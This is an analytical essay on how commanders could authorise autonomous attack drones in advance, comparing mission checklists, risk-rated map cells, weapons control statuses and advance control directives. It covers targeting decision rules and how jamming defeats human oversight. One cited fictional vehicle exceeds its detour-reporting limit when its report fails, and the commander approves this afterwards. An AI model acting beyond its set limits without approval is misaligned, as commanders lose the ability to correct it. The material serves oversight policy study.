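An operator can stop a weapon only while they can communicate with it. This is seldom a problem for Patriot or Aegis, because the crew sits at the controls. An attack drone flies away from its operator, often over areas where the enemy is jamming radio signals. It looks for targets that may not be threatening anyone at the time. Several writers in 2025 and 2026 therefore proposed replacing some of the supervision with permission that a commander gives before launch, for a particular mission, place and period.

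### Why attack drones fit the charts badly

Michael Carey, president of the American Society for AI, thinks the war in Ukraine has made it unworkable to require human approval for every shot. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), an essay for the Lieber Institute, West Point's centre for the law of war, he writes that approval needs a radio link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare. One Ukrainian commander says drones make movement close to suicidal within about 25 kilometres of the front on either side. Jamming there routinely cuts the link, and some drones then finish the attack by themselves. The operator's part often ends when the drone locks on to a target, hundreds of metres before it hits.

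Even with a working link, an operator may have too many drones to watch. Suppose each drone reports a possible target every two minutes, and the operator needs 15 seconds to check it. Eight drones take up all the operator's time. With 16, the operator must either ignore half the reports or spend half as long on each. Ukraine plans to have fewer operators supervising more aircraft.

A drone's surroundings also change quickly. At 30 metres a second, it covers 18 kilometres in ten minutes and may pass over homes, friendly troops and empty fields. Question 3 of the employment chart is whether the weapon can tell its target from other traffic "here", and the answer may differ in each place.

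Question 4 is whether there is too little time to approve each shot. For a ship facing a salvo of missiles, the answer is yes. A drone that has found a parked tank usually has plenty of time, so the chart requires approval, which jamming may make impossible. If drones then hold fire, the enemy could disarm a whole fleet of them with jammers. The tank may not be an immediate danger, which is a reason to accept holding fire, but it might attack an hour later. Carey acknowledges that drones that trail an optical fibre can still receive approval, because nobody can jam the fibre.

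In *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (Council on Foreign Relations, October 2026), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn urge lawmakers to ask how autonomous a weapon is rather than whether it is autonomous. An attack drone's degree of autonomy could change several times in one flight.

### Deveraux's four pillars

Deveraux, a US Army major, thinks people are always "in the loop" because they design the weapon, choose its mission and decide where and when to use it. He wants the Pentagon to specify what they must do before activating it, and groups the requirements under four "pillars".

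Under **certification**, the armed forces would use classroom work and simulated missions to train and certify anyone who plans for or operates autonomous weapons. The Army already uses this approach to train the soldiers who observe and direct its fire. One organisation, such as the Army's artillery or aviation centre, would be in charge of the training and doctrine.

**Authority** concerns which commander may release the weapon. A division or joint task force might control drones that fly deep into enemy territory, while a brigade or battalion controls less controversial ones. Deveraux warns that reserving the decision for the defence secretary would make the weapons much less useful in battle. He would consider the directive's requirement for appropriate human judgement met if a certified staff had planned a lawful attack.

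**Restrictions** would include some general bans, for example on attacking people or wheeled vehicles that look like civilian ones. Deveraux wants most limits to come from the staff planning the operation, who would work through a checklist:

- the flight path, the engagement area, and how long the weapon may operate without human contact;
- the permitted targets for this weapon in this phase of the operation;
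- the tactical reason for using it, such as jammed communications, a lack of air support or an emergency.

**Accountability** covers what happens after a mistake. Units would have to report and investigate unintended engagements, and the Pentagon could keep a database of them, as it does for aviation accidents. Deveraux considers such mistakes inevitable and does not think each one should end a commander's or operator's career.

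He then applies the pillars to three types of mission.

| Mission | Earlier example | Future example |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting important targets | A Tomahawk missile of the 1980s that searched for ships beyond the horizon | Drones that search chosen areas for radars, rocket launchers and command posts |
| Protection | Patriot and Aegis | A "bubble" of small drones that ram enemy drones above a unit |
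| Denying terrain | CAPTOR, the mine that released a torpedo | An "aerial minefield" of drones that attacks supply convoys |

If the staff describes the target too broadly, the weapon could attack civilians. Deveraux suggests that the aerial minefield could attack any group of three or more vehicles on an enemy supply route. If civilians use the same road, three lorries full of refugees would meet that condition.

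Deveraux treats missile defence separately, as teamwork between people and machines rather than the use of an autonomous weapon, because operators watch the weapon while it is in automatic mode and eventually switch it back. He thinks people accept automatic fire here partly because a missile leaves only seconds to respond, and partly because they believe the operators provide real oversight. He doubts the second reason and concludes that the most important human decisions come before the engagement, but sees no need to examine Patriot further.

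His own argument suggests that he should. If the important decisions come beforehand, the four pillars would be just as useful for Patriot. Certification, for example, would address Hawley's complaint about poorly trained crews.

An operator would normally supervise the drone bubble on a tablet, but the commander could drop this requirement if the enemy was about to overrun the unit. Deveraux argues that such emergencies call for less certainty about targets. Friendly aircraft are also most likely to come to help at these times, and he admits that the drones may struggle to tell friend from foe. Staff who plan for such an emergency therefore also need to plan how rescuers will get through.

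### Carey's map cells

Carey wants commanders to choose a program and a map before launch. The program states which kinds of target the drone may attack, under what rules and with how much autonomy. Aegis crews already do something like this with doctrine statements. But a single program would have to suit the most dangerous place on the drone's route, which would leave most of the drone's autonomy unused elsewhere. Changing the program in flight requires a working link.

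The map is meant to solve this problem. Commanders would divide the area of operations into cells and give each one a risk class, a ceiling on autonomy and an expiry time. Each drone would have a certified rating for each program, reflecting how confident people can be that it will carry out the program correctly. A drone might attack a defined class of target by itself in a cell with no civilians or friendly troops, but it would need a much higher rating, or direct human control, in a cell with a hospital. Because the drone carries the map and a clock, it can switch programs at a cell boundary without receiving a message.

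Armed forces already use similar limits, such as no-fire areas and "kill boxes" (areas where forces may attack for a set period). Patriot crews of the 1980s could also set "weapons hold" for particular zones. Carey adds the ceiling on autonomy and the certified rating.

The chart below is one way to turn the proposal into decision blocks.

| Decision block | If yes | If no or unknown |
|---|---|---|
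| 1. Does the drone know its position well enough to tell which cell the target is in? | Go to question 2 | No fire |
| 2. Is the permission for that cell still in force? | Go to question 3 | No fire until someone loads a new permission |
| 3. Is the target of a class that the program allows? | Go to question 4 | No fire |
| 4. Is the drone's rating high enough for it to attack by itself in that cell? | Attack | Go to question 5 |
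| 5. Can an operator approve the attack over a working link? | Attack if the operator approves | No fire |

Carey writes mainly about the cell the drone is in, but the question in the chart is about the target's cell, because otherwise a drone above an empty field could dive at something in the next village.

### One drone, three cells

In an example with invented numbers, a drone has a program for attacking tanks and a rating of 6 out of 10. To attack by itself, it needs a rating of 9 in the village cell, 8 in the cell occupied by a friendly platoon, and 4 in the empty cell beyond. All three permissions run from 14:00 to 14:40.

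At 14:05 the drone finds an enemy tank between two houses in the village. Its rating is too low and the link is jammed, so it holds fire.

At 14:10 the drone reaches the platoon and mistakes one of the platoon's vehicles for an enemy tank. Its rating is again too low, but the link works here, so the drone asks its operator, who knows where the platoon is and refuses. If the link had been jammed, the drone would have held fire anyway. The map protects the platoon from the drone's mistake because it relies on the staff's knowledge of where the platoon was, not on the drone's camera.

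At 14:20, over the empty ground, the drone finds another tank. Its rating is high enough, and it attacks without asking anyone.

Now suppose the enemy begins jamming satellite navigation at 14:10. The drone has to estimate its position from its own movements, and the possible error grows by 30 metres a minute. By 14:20 it could be 300 metres from its estimated position. A tank that seems to be 200 metres inside the empty cell could be 100 metres inside the platoon's cell. The answer to question 1 is therefore no, and the drone holds fire.

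Carey anticipates this drift and would not certify a drone to act by itself in a cell if its position could be wrong by more than the cell can tolerate. If the empty cell is a square two kilometres on each side, surrounded by cells with stricter limits, the drone can attack only targets that appear farther from the boundary than its possible error.

| Minutes without satellite navigation | Possible error | Part of the cell where the drone may attack by itself |
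|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m | 100% |
| 10 | 300 m | 49% |
| 20 | 600 m | 16% |
| 30 | 900 m | 1% |

Smaller cells can follow the edges of a village more closely, but drift makes them useless sooner. In a cell with sides of one kilometre, only 16 per cent of the area would still be usable after ten minutes.

The time limit works similarly. If headwinds delay the drone until 14:41, the permission has expired and the drone drops to its most restrictive mode. Bell (2025), a US Army colonel, also argues in *Navigating the Minefield* that a weapon should generally hold fire when it loses its link. Bell would allow exceptions for situations that commanders had examined beforehand, within strict limits on area and time, if the weapon could return to base or deactivate itself. Bell cites landmines, which go on killing civilians long after a war, as a warning of what can happen otherwise.

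### Weapons control statuses

The American Mind's *Machines Under Command* proposes a simpler system, in which all autonomous weapons would operate under the statuses that Patriot crews use: "weapons free", "weapons tight" and "weapons hold". Only "free" would let a weapon attack targets it had not identified as hostile. Under "hold", a weapon could attack only in self-defence or on a specific order.

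The commander's choice would depend on how hard it is to tell targets apart. A weapon that attacks warships in the Taiwan Strait during a declared conflict might operate under "free" or "tight", because warships are large and there is little civilian traffic in the article's scenario. In central Tehran, where fighters and civilians share the streets, the same weapon would be under "hold", and a person would have to authorise each attack.

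Commanders already know these terms, which helps in a crisis. On the drone's route, they could set "hold" over the village and the platoon and "tight" over the empty ground. But a status does not show whether the weapon's identification is reliable. "Weapons tight" would probably not have saved the Tornado, because Patriot's software had identified it as a hostile missile.

The American Mind also answers the objection that commanders cannot be trusted to choose the status. The public already trusts the same commanders to choose it for weapons that people operate, where a wrong choice can also kill civilians. This is a fair reply about the commander's judgement, but it does not address how the order is carried out. If a commander wrongly orders "weapons free", some of a hundred soldiers may notice and hold fire, while a hundred drones with the same software are likely to make the same mistake.

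### Advance control directives

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes an "advance control directive", in which a commander would state beforehand what an autonomous system may do when events move too fast for people to follow, or so slowly that people stop paying attention. The idea comes from the advance care directive in medicine, which records the treatments a patient would accept if they later became unable to decide.

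The commander would prepare it with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and experienced operators. They would slow down a fast engagement in simulation, so that the commander could consider each decision, or speed up a long patrol. The resulting document would cover nine subjects:

1. the system's capabilities and weaknesses;
2. the conditions it can operate in;
3. the authorised missions and their limits;
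4. the legal obligations;
5. the commander's goals and attitude to risk;
6. which functions the manufacturer answers for and which the commander does;
7. safety procedures;
8. what to do with a damaged system;
9. the records it must keep.

The directive could set out what the drone should do about the tank in the village if the link failed. It would be more thorough than a weapons control status, but writing one for every flight would take far too long. Devitt expects armed forces to build and update a library of documents for each weapon.

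Devitt also warns that medical directives often fail to improve patients' outcomes, because illnesses change quickly and few conversations cover enough of the possibilities. War is at least as unpredictable. Devitt replies that a machine, unlike a patient, cannot change its mind, and that people can restrict it to functions they can plan for. This makes the machine more likely to follow the plan, but it does not improve the plan.

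*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) adopts Devitt's term but favours giving the machine a goal and some freedom in how to reach it. In its fictional example, a robotic vehicle carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander has told it to report any detour that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent, the vehicle's report fails to get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour afterwards.

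Carey's drone acts more cautiously when its permission runs out, whereas this vehicle acts more independently when it loses contact. The difference makes sense because stopping the vehicle could kill the patient, while for a drone hunting tanks, wrongly holding fire is usually safer than wrongly firing. Missile defence is harder because both firing and holding fire can kill people on the weapon's own side.

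### Civilians who move, and ratings that are wrong

A map that is correct when a commander signs it can be wrong an hour later. Suppose a staff marks 200 cells as empty, and each has a 2 per cent chance per hour that civilians will enter. About four cells will be wrong after one hour, and about 23 after six. If permissions last one hour, ten officers sharing the work have three minutes to review each cell. If permissions last six hours, they have 18 minutes. Shorter permissions keep the map more accurate, but they can overload the officers, just as too many drones can overload an operator.

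Carey accepts that keeping the map correct is "the real work", but replies that staffs already gather the necessary intelligence and that commanders can choose cells large enough for a person to review properly. Carey also expects AI to draft the maps eventually, while people keep the final decision. But large cells are less precise, and an officer who approves a machine-drafted cell in three minutes may exercise no more independent judgement than an operator who approves a target in seconds.

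Jamming makes this worse. A commander who learns at 14:15 that a family has entered the previously empty cell cannot warn a jammed drone, which is permitted to attack there until 14:40. The expiry time should therefore depend on how long the commander can accept being unable to correct a mistake.

Knowing where something is can also mislead people about what it is, as the standing order about tracks from Iran did on Vincennes.

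Ratings have a similar weakness, because testers cannot try a drone in every place or against every trick. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that reports an enemy truck with 95 per cent confidence when it is pointed at cardboard cut-outs. The figure measures how well the image fits the software's model of a truck, not how likely a truck is to be there. ARI adds that current AI models are most fragile in the conditions where autonomy is most useful. Testers may therefore have rated a drone in much easier conditions than those where it has to act alone.

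Carey answers that certification will never be perfect but is a familiar problem. Deveraux thinks the armed forces are unlikely to field a weapon that cannot identify its targets well enough. Patriot is a counterexample, since the armed forces used it in war in 2003 despite an identification fault that testers had already found. His mishap database is a better answer, because testers could lower a rating after failures in the field. But he expects many strikes by hunting drones to go unobserved, so the worst mistakes might never be recorded.

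### Who answers for a signed map

Carey complains that an operator who approves machine-chosen targets in seconds is often "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature". A commander who signs 200 cells in advance without studying them does much the same thing.

Carey replies that a map gives investigators something definite to examine, because every boundary has an author, a rating, a time and an expiry. They can ask whether the cell was classified correctly, the certification was honest, and the operation justified the permission. The American Mind makes a similar argument for statuses, because a named commander decides each one.

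Records like these help identify who decided, but do not show that the person thought carefully. Devitt sets a stricter test. Courts give more weight to a medical directive when the patient was well informed and had talked with experts repeatedly. By the same reasoning, a commander who received misleading or incomplete information has not really made the decision. This protects honest commanders, but careless ones could use it as an excuse. The testers therefore have to answer for the rating, and the intelligence staff for what they said was in the cell.

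### The seven employment questions again

| Proposal | Questions it answers better | Questions it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Deveraux's framework | 2, 4 and 5, through the checklist; 7, by naming the level of command | 3, because certifying people does not test the weapon's identification |
| Carey's map cells | 3, by answering it for each place; 5, through boundaries and expiry times | 4, whether autonomy is needed at all; 6 |
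| Weapons control statuses | 7, through an order everyone understands | 3, whether the identification is right; 5, because a status need not expire |
| Advance control directives | 1, by examining the weapon for a particular mission; 7, by recording who answers for what | 3, if the surroundings change; 6 |

Question 6 is whether a trained operator can see what the weapon is doing and stop it. Deveraux's certification would improve the operator's training, but none of the proposals would let an operator stop a drone whose link is jammed. Under the current employment chart, that drone is not allowed to fire. Using Carey's map beyond radio contact would require changing question 6 to whether the permitted targets, area and time are so limited that the commander would accept the result even if nobody could intervene. The answer might be yes for a tank in an empty field over the next ten minutes,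 but it would probably be no for a road that civilians use.
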